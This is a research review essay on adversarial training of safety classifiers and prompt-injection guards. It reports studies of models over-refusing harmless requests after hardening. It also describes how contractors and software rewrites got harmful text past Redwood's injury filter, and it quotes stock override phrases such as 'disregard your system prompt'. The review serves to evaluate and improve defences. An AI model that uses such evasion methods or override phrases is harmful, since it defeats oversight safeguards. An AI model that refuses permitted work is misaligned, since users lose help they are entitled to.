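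The finding about failed attempts is more likely to apply, since it depends on how developers select examples and not on the balance of labels. In the third round of the 2019 experiment, more than four in five attempts failed to get past the classifiers, and none of those messages counted towards that round's 1,000 attacks. Including some of them would have given A3 more of the obvious offensive messages that the attacks lacked, without anyone having to write new ones.

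## The injury-filter experiment

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reported the opposite of the 2019 result. Redwood Research trained a classifier to block story sentences in which somebody gets hurt, then hardened it in three rounds. Afterwards, attackers needed twice as long to fool the classifier, and its results on ordinary stories stayed about the same.

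However, every version of the classifier missed only two or three harmful sentences in the test on ordinary data, which is too few to tell whether one version was worse than another. The same team later found that the classifier had learned little from the attacks, so its performance on ordinary data may have held steady because the classifier had barely changed.

### A filter for stories

A language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. A classifier, a version of DeBERTa with 304 million parameters, scores the new sentence. If the score is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and tries again, up to 100 times. A sentence counts as harmful if it introduces an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, or reveals that an earlier injury was worse than it seemed. Illness and death also count. Redwood aimed for zero failures because it used injuries as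 a stand-in for catastrophes that a future AI system must never cause.

The first version, called the baseline, trained on 166,210 story snippets, about 10% of them harmful. Three rounds of attack followed.

| Round | Source of the attacks | Snippets | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors wrote them by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| 2 | The language model GPT-3 paraphrased earlier attacks | 12,514 | 21% |
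| 3 | Contractors rewrote harmful snippets with the help of software | 4,904 | 62% |

In the third round, the software highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

Contractors could submit an attack only if the classifier scored it below 5% and they believed it was harmful, but labellers marked more than half of the handwritten attacks as safe. Redwood trained on these too, so the training data from the three rounds included about 12,600 safe snippets that resembled attacks, twice the number of harmful ones. These safe examples, which the 2019 attack data lacked, should have made the classifier less likely to associate the style of the attacks with harm.

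Each round's attacks replaced an equal number of ordinary snippets, so all four versions trained on 166,210 snippets. The baseline, which trained only on ordinary snippets, therefore serves as a control. In the final version's training data, attacks made up 11% of all snippets and about 30% of the harmful ones.

Redwood trained 25 classifiers for each version, varying the random seed and the learning rate, and kept the one that missed the fewest harmful snippets in a separate tuning set. If hardening made most training runs worse but left the best run unharmed, the published results would not show the damage.

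### Ordinary stories and new attacks

For the ordinary test, Redwood collected 100,033 new snippets without searching for injuries. At least two people labelled each one, and 2,447 (2.4%) were harmful.

| Version | Harmful snippets missed (of 2,447) | False positive rate | 95% interval | Estimated share of injuries in filtered stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 25.5% | 25.3–25.8% | 0.0030% |
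| + handwritten attacks | 3 | 27.0% | 26.7–27.3% | 0.0049% |
| + paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% | 27.5–28.1% | 0.0034% |
| + tool-assisted rewrites | 2 | 24.5% | 24.2–24.8% | 0.0022% |

The last column estimates how often an injury would get through when the whole system writes stories. The estimate gives extra weight to story openings for which the system has to discard many sentences, because each new attempt is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. The 95% intervals all start at zero, and their upper ends range from 0.0056% to 0.010%. Ziegler and colleagues warn that these intervals are probably too narrow.

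The gain in robustness was much clearer. With the software, contractors took 13 minutes on average to get a harmful snippet past the baseline and 26 minutes to get one past the final version. Without it, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. The final version also caught most of the attacks written against earlier versions. Attacks that beat the final version worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so most of its remaining weaknesses predated the hardening.

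A reader of Redwood Research's announcement objected that doubling the attackers' effort was a small gain for a project that had hoped for near-perfect reliability. Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, replied that the 4,900 examples from the strongest attack were very few for a model of that size.

### What two misses can show

If a classifier misses 2 of 2,447 harmful snippets, its measured miss rate is 0.08%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

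Comparing two versions is harder still. The baseline and the final version made four misses between them, two each. If their true miss rates were equal, each miss would be equally likely to come from either version, and the chance of an even split would be 6/16, or 37.5%. If hardening had doubled the miss rate, each miss would have a two-thirds chance of coming from the final version, and the chance of an even split would be

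6 × (2/3)² × (1/3)² = 29.6%.

The observed result is therefore only 1.27 times as likely if hardening had no effect as if it doubled the miss rate. The ratio is 1.8 if hardening tripled the miss rate and 3.2 if it raised it fivefold. The 95% interval for the relative change in the miss rate runs from a 14-fold decrease to a 14-fold increase.

Kaur (2026) uses such ratios in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to measure how much a safety test can establish. If failures become rarer while the number of test items stays fixed, the ratio for a test without failures approaches 1, the value at which the test provides no evidence.

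These calculations treat the two versions' misses as independent, although both versions missed one of the same snippets. Comparing the versions snippet by snippet makes a difference slightly easier to detect. It would have been easiest to detect if the final version had missed the same two snippets as the baseline plus some new ones. Even then, the final version would have needed six new misses, eight in total, for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a tripling from two misses to six would not have been significant.

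A test large enough to reliably detect a doubling of the failure rate would have been expensive. Kaur calculates that a test needs 4,670 prompts for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 0.08% to 0.16% takes about 29,000 harmful snippets, 12 times as many as Redwood had. Only one snippet in 41 was harmful, so Redwood would have had to label about 1.2 million snippets. It estimated that sampling and labelling 30,000 would cost about $10,000, so the larger test would have cost roughly $400,000.

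Labelling errors could also easily outweigh a difference of one miss. The first two labellers disagreed on 391 of the ordinary snippets, and a third person decided those cases. Four snippets account for all nine misses in the table, and the researchers judged only one of them clearly harmful. The first three versions missed that snippet and the final version caught it. If only clear injuries counted, hardening would have reduced the misses from one to zero, which is no more informative than a comparison of two misses with two.

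### Why the false alarms are less reassuring than they look

The false positive rates are much more precise because they rest on 97,586 safe snippets. The four classifiers' intervals don't overlap, so their rates did differ. But the rate rose in the first two rounds and then fell below its starting point, which doesn't suggest that hardening made the classifier steadily worse. Most false alarms were on snippets that all four versions flagged. The loss in 2019 consisted of extra false alarms, so these figures look like good evidence that nothing similar happened here.

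The way Redwood set the thresholds weakens that evidence. For each version, Redwood asked people to compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, then chose the lowest threshold that kept the filtered sentences about as good. This effectively limited how much text each version could block. If hardening had made a version worse at telling harmful text from safe text, that version would have needed a higher threshold to stay within the limit. Much of the damage would then have appeared as extra misses, which the test was too small to detect.

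This procedure did have one advantage over the 2019 experiment. Redwood tuned every version's threshold on ordinary stories, so it didn't test the hardened classifiers on ordinary data with a threshold meant for attacks.

The chosen thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%, so the system discarded a sentence even if the classifier gave it only a one-in-450 chance of being harmful. At these thresholds, each version blocked about a quarter of safe snippets, and about ten in eleven of the snippets it flagged were safe. During story writing, the system rejected 50–60% of the language model's proposed sentences.

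This is acceptable for a story generator, which can write another sentence that readers will like about as much, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of its users' safe requests would be impractical. Services usually need a false positive rate of a few per cent at most, and the misses in Redwood's main table don't show how hardening affects recall at that rate.

Ziegler and colleagues recognised that the chosen thresholds were too strict to show differences between the versions, so they also plotted recall against the false positive rate at 20 thresholds, from 0.01% to 10%. At the higher thresholds, the classifiers missed noticeably more of the harmful snippets, but the versions with more adversarial training still didn't look worse.

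This graph is the paper's best evidence that hardening did no harm, because it covers a range where a loss could show. But the paper gives no miss counts for it. If the classifiers missed 5% of harmful snippets at the highest threshold, each would have about 120 misses. A one-third increase would then stand out, but a 10% increase could still be due to chance.

The ordinary test was also narrower than Redwood intended. Because of a sorting mistake, the model that wrote the sentences had trained largely on fan fiction about one teenage spy. Ziegler told Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the test may have covered only certain kinds of injury. A classifier could have passed it despite having become worse at recognising other kinds.

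### How little the classifier learned

Ziegler published a follow-up, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), under his username four months after the paper. It reports a test of the classifier on the tool-assisted attacks that Redwood had held back from training. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, the classifier labelled more than 99% of them as safe, although 67% were harmful according to the paper. It therefore caught at most 15 of the roughly 1,000 harmful attacks.

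The classifier could still become harder to fool because the filter's threshold was so low. The system would block an attack if its score rose from just 0.1% to 0.3%. Adversarial training could therefore double the time attackers needed by changing the classifier's scores only slightly, which probably wouldn't make it much worse on ordinary stories.

dmz attributes the poor fit to the size of the model and the number of examples, about 6,000. The small share of attacks in the training data may also have limited the damage. In the earlier example with two parabolas, a share of 11% adds only 1.3% of the cost of training on attacks alone. Redwood showed the classifier each harmful snippet up to five times, which could raise the share to about 18% and the cost to about 3%.

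Redwood also tried repeating the adversarial examples three to five times more often. Ziegler and colleagues report that the effect on performance "seemed close to zero", though they didn't measure it rigorously. If extra repetition didn't help the classifier learn the attacks, Redwood might have needed a larger model or more varied attacks. Either could have made the classifier more robust, and possibly noticeably worse on ordinary data.

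The classifier could still miss blatant injuries. After the paper came out, a Redwood researcher spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting software and produced a snippet in which a character plainly and violently dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being harmful, which was below the threshold. Redwood had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet harmful, so they had mostly produced borderline cases. As a result, the classifier had little training on blatant injuries worded to get a low score.

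### Redwood's revised verdict

In the follow-up, Redwood said that the project "fell well short" of its aim of building a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. Redwood regretted the positive tone of its original announcement and added a correction at the top. But it also said the results didn't show that adversarial training fails, because poor choices in the training process could explain them. Ziegler had already told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". Shlegeris and Greenblatt said in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that the staff working on adversarial training later left, mainly because the project was not going very well.

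dmz also doubts how much of the measured robustness was real. Redwood updated the model only once during the final attack, and many contractors found a simple tactic and used it repeatedly. The follow-up suspects that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier "recognizing telltale signs of the adversarial examples" and becoming wary of text that carried them. With more frequent updates, such attacks would have stopped working, and contractors would have had to write attacks that looked like ordinary stories.

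This suspicion would explain why hardening neither helped nor hurt on ordinary data. If the classifier learned to detect odd phrases left behind by word-by-word editing, that would rarely affect its results on ordinary stories, which seldom contain such phrases. The 2019 attacks, by contrast, used everyday words that were also common in harmless messages.

The timing results count slightly against the suspicion. Attacks made without the software also took about twice as long against the final version, so the classifier can't have learned only the marks the software left. However, the first round of training included handwritten attacks, so the classifier could also have learned the contractors' favourite tactics.

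Redwood's data could help settle the question, because one can test for a surface cue by checking how a classifier treats safe text that contains it. Contractors made 1,584 new tool-assisted rewrites to test the four versions, and labellers judged about 250 of them to be safe. If the final version flagged many more than the baseline did of the safe rewrites aimed at earlier versions, it had probably become more prone to flag edited text in general. However, the paper reports only how many harmful rewrites each version missed.

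## Diagnostic tests of what guard models flag by mistake

Several teams have tested whether guard models for detecting prompt injection also flag harmless text that shares features with attacks. A prompt injection is text meant to make an AI system abandon its instructions, such as a web page's hidden command to ignore earlier orders. These attacks often contain words such as "ignore" and "override", but programmers also use those words when they ask about warnings and settings.

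Most of the guards flagged harmless prompts more often when the prompts contained several such words. Only a few experiments compared the same model before and after adversarial training, and their results depend on the training method.

### Changing one feature at a time

To test whether a surface cue, such as a trigger word or a position in the prompt, affects a guard model, testers write harmless prompts with the cue and matching ones without it. They then compare how often the guard flags each set. Every flag is a false positive, so the difference between the two rates is the effect of the cue.

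In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on guards that judge an assistant's replies. They paired each of 250 harmless replies with a harmless request and then with a harmful one. Because only the request changed, a guard that judges the reply alone should give the same verdict both times. Qwen3Guard flagged the replies 42 percentage points more often after a harmful request, and WildGuard 31 points more often. For NemoGuard, which has separate instructions for judging requests and replies, the difference was 0.4 points.

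Many tests instead compare prompts that have the feature with ordinary prompts from another source, which may also differ in topic, length or style. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five injection detectors nearly 4,000 ordinary safe prompts and 113 harmless prompts that each contained three trigger words, meaning words common in attacks and rare elsewhere. LakeraGuard, a commercial detector, flagged 9.1% of the first set and 58.5% of the second. When the researchers deleted the trigger words from the second set, it still flagged 47.7%. The words therefore explain only about 11 of the 49 percentage points between the two sets, and other differences between the sets explain the rest. For another detector, ProtectAI v2, the words explained 30 of 40 points.

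To measure what adversarial training changed, testers have to run the same test on a model before and after it and check whether the feature's effect grew.

### How a classifier learns the word instead of the attack

Suppose "override" appears in 0.5% of the safe messages in a training set and 2% of the harmful ones. By Bayes' rule, the word multiplies the odds that a message is harmful by 2/0.5 = 4. If a message would otherwise have a 1% chance of being harmful (odds of 1 to 99), the word raises that chance to about 4% (odds of 4 to 99).

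The developers then add a round of attacks, many of which use the word, so that it appears in 30% of harmful messages and still in 0.5% of safe ones. The word now multiplies the odds that a message is harmful by 60, and the same message scores 38%. If the message contains a second word that is equally common in each group, and the classifier treats the two as independent evidence, together they multiply the odds by 3,600 and the score reaches 97%.

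More training on the same data does little to stop a guard from relying on the word "override". Only one safe message in 200 contains it, so a guard that wrongly flagged all of those would still label 99.5% of safe messages correctly. As Lek and colleagues point out, a guard that learns only to give the right verdict can ignore the rest of the text once a few words are enough. If "override" also appeared in 15% of safe messages, its presence would only double the odds that a message is unsafe.

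Large language models can interpret a word in context, so they don't have to make this mistake. It is directly visible in a simpler model. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a logistic regression, which gives every word a weight, to tell prompt injections from safe prompts. Apart from very common words such as "and", the words with the highest weights included "disregard", "instructions", "system" and "hidden". Terms for overriding instructions also appeared in 23% of 872 harmless prompts, which were selected from public collections because they touched on security or AI. When a prompt asked for an explanation of why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky, the classifier put the chance that it was an attack at 72%.

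### The same model before and after defence training

Li and colleagues come closest to testing causation because they compared two language models, Llama 3 and Mistral, with versions of the same models trained to resist injections using two methods, StruQ and SecAlign. StruQ teaches a model to follow instructions in one marked part of the prompt and ignore any in the part reserved for data. SecAlign teaches it to prefer good responses to bad ones when a prompt contains an injection. Both methods train an assistant rather than a separate safety classifier, but in the trigger-word test the models acted as classifiers, answering yes or no to whether a prompt was an injection.

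The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, is the difference in percentage points.

| Model | Ordinary safe prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with three trigger words flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 2.2% | 7.1% | 4.9 |
| Llama 3 + StruQ | 0.7% | 12.4% | 11.7 |
| Llama 3 + SecAlign | 0.0% | 15.9% | 15.9 |
| Mistral, no defence | 0.9% | 2.7% | 1.8 |
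| Mistral + StruQ | 11.0% | 15.0% | 4.0 |
| Mistral + SecAlign | 0.1% | 0.0% | −0.1 |

With Llama 3, defence training lowered false positives on ordinary prompts and raised them on prompts with trigger words. A team that tested only ordinary prompts would have seen an improvement. Llama 3 flagged 8 of the 113 trigger-word prompts before training, 14 after StruQ and 18 after SecAlign. With counts this small, the rise to 14 could easily be chance, while the rise to 18 is about twice its standard error.

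Mistral didn't follow this pattern. It flagged far more prompts of both kinds after StruQ and almost none after SecAlign. The effect of trigger words therefore grew clearly in only one of the four cases. The paper's much larger headline figure, a rise of up to 50% from a single trigger word, comes from LakeraGuard, which has no undefended version for comparison. The prompts in that test also contained three trigger words each, not one.

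The position test produced bigger changes. Each prompt contained two unrelated exam questions, and a question counted as refused if no answer to it was found in the output. These are the results for questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 + StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 + SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
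| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral + StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral + SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

For Llama 3, the second question was in the part of the prompt reserved for data, where training had taught the model to ignore instructions. Skipping the question was therefore close to the intended behaviour, even though the system message asked for both answers. Mistral's prompt had no such division, so its results are better evidence that the models had learned to ignore text because it comes later in the prompt.

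But the paper also describes the undefended models as receiving each question in a separate prompt, so the models compared in the table may differ in both the defense and the number of questions per prompt. A smaller test avoids this problem by giving both versions of Mistral 173 prompts of five questions each. The undefended version kept answering to the end, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on. Even then, a missing answer isn't always a refusal. StruQ also made Llama 3's outputs shorter, and a model that has learned to be brief may stop after one answer.

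Li and colleagues designed their third test to show that defended models do worse on topics absent from their defence training. For Llama 3, average accuracy on three sets of exam questions fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and 22.4% with SecAlign. For Mistral, it fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and 10.1% with SecAlign. But the test had no familiar topics for comparison. Three of the four averages for defended models also match those from the two-question prompts, so the drop is probably due more to unanswered second questions than to unfamiliar topics.

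*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026), by two of the same researchers, tested models on 61 harmless technical texts containing security terms, such as advice on bypassing certificate checks during software development. The models refused none of these texts before StruQ or SecAlign training and between 25% and 71% afterward. Meanwhile, Llama 3's refusal rate on 289 actual attacks fell from 83% to 37% with StruQ and 27% with SecAlign. A lower threshold for refusal would have raised both rates, so Llama 3 had become worse at telling harmful from harmless text, at least on these deliberately difficult examples.

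Meta's own version of SecAlign, trained on Llama 3.1, refused 0.2% of harmless texts, compared with 0.6% before training, which suggests that defence training doesn't have to cause false refusals. Both figures are smaller than one text in 61, so they must come from a larger test set.

Neither study had a control model that received the same amount of new training without attacks, so some of the harm may come from the new prompt format or from retraining in general. In Li and Zhao's tests, the StruQ models produced invalid commands at the first step of about 70% of harmless tasks, before they had read any outside text that could contain an attack. That looks more like general damage than a learned association between certain words and attacks.

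### NotInject and the guards of 2024

The trigger-word prompts in Li and colleagues' test came from NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that Li and Liu (2024) built in *InjecGuard* to measure false positives. Li and Liu ranked words by how often they appeared in attacks and in safe text, and picked those that ranked much higher in attacks. A language model and then three people with security expertise removed words that had no real connection with attacks, leaving 113. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, used these words to write 113 harmless prompts with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three.

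The injection detectors of the time wrongly flagged many of the 339 prompts in NotInject. PromptGuard flagged 99% of them, Deepset 95%, Fmops 94% and ProtectAI v2 43%. The first three also flagged between 65% and 73% of ordinary safe prompts, so trigger words were only part of the cause. Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, flagged only one NotInject prompt, but it caught only 28% of attacks.

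Li and Liu tested their own detector before and after adding 435 training examples of injections hidden in formats such as emails, tables and computer code, which brought the training set to about 77,000 examples. The share of attacks caught rose from 70% to 76%. False positives fell from 21% to 19% on ordinary prompts but rose from 25% to 36% on NotInject, which contains safe prompts with trigger words. Llama 3 also improved on ordinary safe prompts and got worse on those with trigger words.

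But Li and Liu trained each version only once. Shire and Kim trained the same kind of model, a version of DeBERTa, five times with different random seeds. Across those runs, its false positive rate on a similar set of specially written prompts had a standard deviation of 8.6 points. An 11-point difference between two single runs could therefore be due to chance.

To reduce the false positives, Li and Liu fed the trained detector every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so the detector was giving too much weight to any token it flagged. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless prompts containing those tokens, and the researchers added them to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. False positives on NotInject fell to 13%, and the share of attacks caught rose slightly, to 77%. These results probably make the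 detector look better than it is, because the same language model wrote both the new training examples and the test, following the same instructions.

Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, placed trigger phrases, which are typical of attacks, in realistic requests to six kinds of assistant. A harmless request might ask for flights on a certain date, then use a trigger phrase to introduce a second harmless question. ProtectAI v2 flagged 27% of these harmless requests to a Python programming assistant and 82% of those to a travel assistant, so the effect of a trigger phrase may depend heavily on the text around it.

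Some of the other CAPTURE results are hard to believe. InjecGuard, Li and Liu's improved detector, flagged at least 98% of harmless requests to five of the assistants and missed at least 98% of the attacks on them. Reversing its verdicts would have made it almost perfect, so the evaluation may have swapped the two labels. The same mistake would explain why Fmops, which had flagged 94% of NotInject, flagged nothing in CAPTURE. Kholkar and Ahuja's own detector, trained on prompts made the same way as the test prompts, flagged at most 2% of CAPTURE's harmless requests but 21% of NotInject.

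### Guards tested in 2026

Lek and colleagues ran NotInject on eight guards. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each one flagged.

| Guard | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
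| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rates are far lower than those of the 2024 detectors, partly because these guards detect harmful content in general and were less likely to learn to associate words like "override" with harm. Each percentage is a share of 113 prompts. Granite's rise from 2 prompts to 12 is unlikely to be chance, but Qwen3Guard's rise from 0 to 4 could be. Still, all six guards that made any mistakes made the most on prompts with three trigger words. This is consistent with each word multiplying the odds of harm, although a sentence written to fit in three such words may also sound odd in other ways.

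LLaDA-Guard is Lek and colleagues' own model, and it works differently from the others. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. To judge a prompt, it hides some of the words and measures how well it can restore them on the assumption that the prompt is safe, then again on the assumption that it is harmful. The score is

log p(text | harmful) − log p(text | safe),

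and the guard flags the prompt if the score is above zero. Every word of the prompt can contribute to this score, so a single suspicious word should have less influence. The researchers also had the same model give a verdict directly, in the usual way, and its F1 was lower on all five benchmarks they tried. They didn't report how that version did on NotInject, so the new method may not be the reason for the perfect score. ShieldGemma, a conventional guard, had one too.

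Over-refusal benchmarks apply the same idea to ordinary safety classifiers, using harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as PHTest's question about how to kill a mosquito. On PHTest, Lek and colleagues found false positive rates from 2% for the largest ShieldGemma model to 72% for the smallest Granite model. WildGuard flagged 23%, the largest Qwen3Guard 20% and Llama Guard 4 7%. LLaDA-Guard flagged 12%, so its clean record on NotInject doesn't extend to every kind of suspicious wording.

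A low rate can also mean that a guard flags little of anything. The largest ShieldGemma averaged an F1 of 36 on six benchmarks that mix harmful and safe text, compared with 85 for both WildGuard and LLaDA-Guard. *TRACE*, however, found that ShieldGemma models flagged too much safe text, so whether a guard seems to flag too much or too little depends on the test.

Another common benchmark, XSTest, has 450 prompts, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses only the 250 safe ones to measure over-refusal. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard, Arbiter, flagged 12 of the 250 safe prompts (4.8%). A later guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) flagged fewer.

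None of these scores shows how much the suspicious wording affects flagging, because that also requires a rate on plain prompts. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports both rates for Llama Guard, which flagged 2.2% of 1,000 prompts from the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench and 1.4% of 805 ordinary prompts, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

### Rare prompts and missing controls

A guard can do badly on these tests and still make few mistakes in daily use. Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector had an F1 of 98.8 on data like its training set, where it flagged 1.2% of safe prompts. It flagged 31% of the 872 harmless prompts about security and AI. If such prompts make up a share q of a service's safe traffic, then

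overall false positive rate = q × 31% + (1 − q) × 1.2%.

When q is 1%, the overall false positive rate is 1.5%, which few operators would notice. At a security company where half of all prompts are about security, it is 16%. If an operator allows only 0.1% false positives in total, those on security prompts alone would be three times the limit, even when q is 1%.

A higher threshold would not have solved the problem. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on all five training runs, and none kept F1 at 95 or above while flagging 10% or less of the 872 prompts. The lowest flag rate that kept F1 at that level averaged 23%. The detector was usually confident when it was wrong, so the harmless prompts it flagged scored about as high as real attacks.

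Test prompts that researchers write themselves may also differ from what users send, so testing only on them can miss false positives. Shire and Kim wrote 600 harmless prompts in addition to the 872 they had collected. When they added 419 disguised harmless examples to the training data, the false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on the written prompts but stayed at 31% on the collected ones.

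The tests also can't show that adversarial training caused most of these mistakes. Developers of the audited guards have rarely published a version trained without attacks, and false positives of this kind can arise with no training at all: a fixed list of suspicious phrases tested by Shire and Kim flagged 23% of the harmless prompts about security and AI, but none of the ordinary safe prompts. To find out whether attacks in the training data caused Granite's errors on NotInject, its developers would have to train a second version on the same amount of data without attacks and run both versions on the same 339 prompts.

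## Experiments that change the training recipe

The surest way to find out what causes a classifier's false alarms is to train it twice, changing only one part of the method. Several research teams have done this, and their experiments show clearly that attack data needs harmless examples as well as harmful ones. Most of the evidence on how much weight to give ordinary data, and on when to stop training, comes from image classifiers. None of these teams compared continuing to train the last version with retraining on all the data, or tested different ways of resetting the threshold.

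### Collecting false alarms as well as misses

Qi and colleagues ran the most direct test on a safety classifier. They started from Qwen3Guard and trained their guard model, DARWIN-Guard, on harmful prompts from one public collection and harmless prompts from OR-Bench. In every round, a program disguises prompts of both kinds to make harmful ones pass as safe and harmless ones set off a false alarm. For each prompt, it stops at the first disguise that makes the guard answer wrongly. If no disguise works within a fixed number of tries, the program keeps the last one. The training data therefore includes failed attacks, which probably helps preserve accuracy on ordinary data, as it did in Kaushik and colleagues' experiment.

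The researchers also trained one version without disguising the harmless prompts and another without any harmless prompts. The table shows how often each version flagged harmless inputs from PIQA, which contains questions about everyday physical tasks, and JBB-Benign, which contains 100 harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

| Harmless prompts in training | PIQA flagged | JBB-Benign flagged |
|---|---|---|
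| Original and disguised | 1.2% | 20.0% |
| Original only | 18.5% | 41.0% |
| None | 41.8% | 75.0% |

The last row is expected, because a guard trained only on harmful examples can get a perfect training score by flagging everything. The middle row is more informative. Qi and colleagues disguise harmless prompts so that the guard doesn't learn to treat an elaborate format as a sign of harm. But PIQA's questions are plain, so learning to flag elaborate formats can't be the main reason the guard in the middle row flagged 18.5% of them. It had probably become more likely to flag text in general. If the researchers didn't replace the disguised harmless prompts they left out, the share of harmful examples in training also rose, which by itself raises every score.

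Recall on harmful prompts also rose in both reduced versions, which Qi and colleagues suggest may reflect more conservative filtering. They didn't compare the three versions at the same false positive rate, so a higher threshold might undo part of the damage.

However, a moved threshold can't explain the full version's improvement over Qwen3Guard. DARWIN-Guard had higher recall on all nine sets of harmful prompts, averaging 95.0% compared with Qwen3Guard's 84.7%, and passed at least as many harmless prompts on all eight harmless test sets. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the disguises. A guard trained without any attacks, on the same number of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound dangerous, might also have improved. Li and Liu's harmless prompts with trigger words had a similar benefit on a smaller scale.

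Including plenty of ordinary data in training doesn't always prevent false alarms. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) examined a chat model that another team had trained to refuse harmful requests even when an attacker adds a computer-generated string to them. Each training batch contained 224 ordinary examples and 32 harmful ones. The hardened model seemed unharmed on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, scoring 61.7% against 60.3% for Zephyr, a chat model built on the same base.

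But testers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the fixed layout that surrounds each user's message in real use. When Xhonneux and colleagues included the template, the hardened model answered only 17 of 40 simple harmless requests, while Zephyr answered all of them. The hardened model also refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, while Zephyr refused none.

The 40 requests were all commands, as were most of the harmful training requests. The hardened model refused "Tell me a story" but told one when asked "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered a polite request for bomb-making instructions. The model had learned to judge requests by their grammatical form, which caused both false refusals and missed attacks. A classifier can fail in the same way, so its developers should test it on harmless messages phrased like the attacks, with the exact instructions and layout it will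 have in deployment.

### The weight on ordinary data

Once a team has its examples, it has to decide how much the ordinary ones should count. Qi and colleagues train their guard by minimising a loss with two parts:

Loss = average of ℓ(G(x̃), y) + λ × average of ℓ(G(x), y).

Here x is an original prompt, x̃ is its disguised version, y is their shared true label, and G is the guard's output. The cross-entropy loss ℓ equals −log p, where p is the probability the guard gives to the correct label. The first term is the guard's loss on disguised prompts, and the second is its loss on the originals, weighted by λ. With λ = 0, the guard trains only on disguised prompts, and as λ grows, training becomes more like ordinary training.

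At λ = 1, an original prompt and its disguised version have equal weight, but they can influence the guard by different amounts. An example's influence on the guard's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the guard gives the correct label. If p is 0.9 for the original and 0.2 for the disguised version, 1 − p is 0.1 and 0.8, so the disguised version has eight times as much influence. The difference shrinks as the guard learns to recognise the disguise.

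Qi and colleagues set the weight λ to 1 in all their experiments, so their results don't show what a different weight would do. Their originals consist of harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, so they aren't a sample of ordinary traffic. An operator who wants to protect accuracy on everyday messages would need to include such messages in the second part.

In experiments by FAR AI, a research organisation, a much heavier weight on attacks usually left accuracy on unattacked data the same or improved it, even when four fifths of the training examples were attacked. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024; latest version 2025) describes the experiments, which trained classifiers for six tasks, such as detecting spam and judging whether a film review is positive. Each round used 1,000 training examples, of which 200 were attacked in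 the first round, 400 in the second, 600 in the third and 800 from the fourth round on.

The kind of attack probably explains this. The program added ten tokens, mostly nonsense, to the end of ordinary examples of both classes, so each attacked example still contained a complete ordinary one. The classifier could learn to ignore the nonsense without changing how it judged normal text. The 2019 attackers, by contrast, wrote new messages in everyday words, and only offensive ones. FAR AI's tests could also have missed a small drop in performance. They used 500 unattacked examples, so an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about one percentage point. Accuracy can also hide a rise in false alarms.

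When attacks are harder to separate from ordinary data, the two parts of the loss can work against each other. Each part has a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which small changes to the model raise that loss fastest. Training steps in the opposite direction. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, measured the two gradients in image classifiers and found that they often conflict. Their measure of conflict is

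μ = |g₁| × |g₂| × (1 − cos φ),

where g₁ is the gradient for ordinary images, g₂ is the one for attacked images, and φ is the angle between them. They proved that the upper limit on μ grows with the square of the attack's strength.

If a model has two parameters and the gradients of its two losses are g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.8, 0.6), their average is (0.1, 0.3). A small step against this average lowers each loss only a tenth as fast as training on that loss alone would. If the gradients were exactly opposite, the average would be zero and training would stop.

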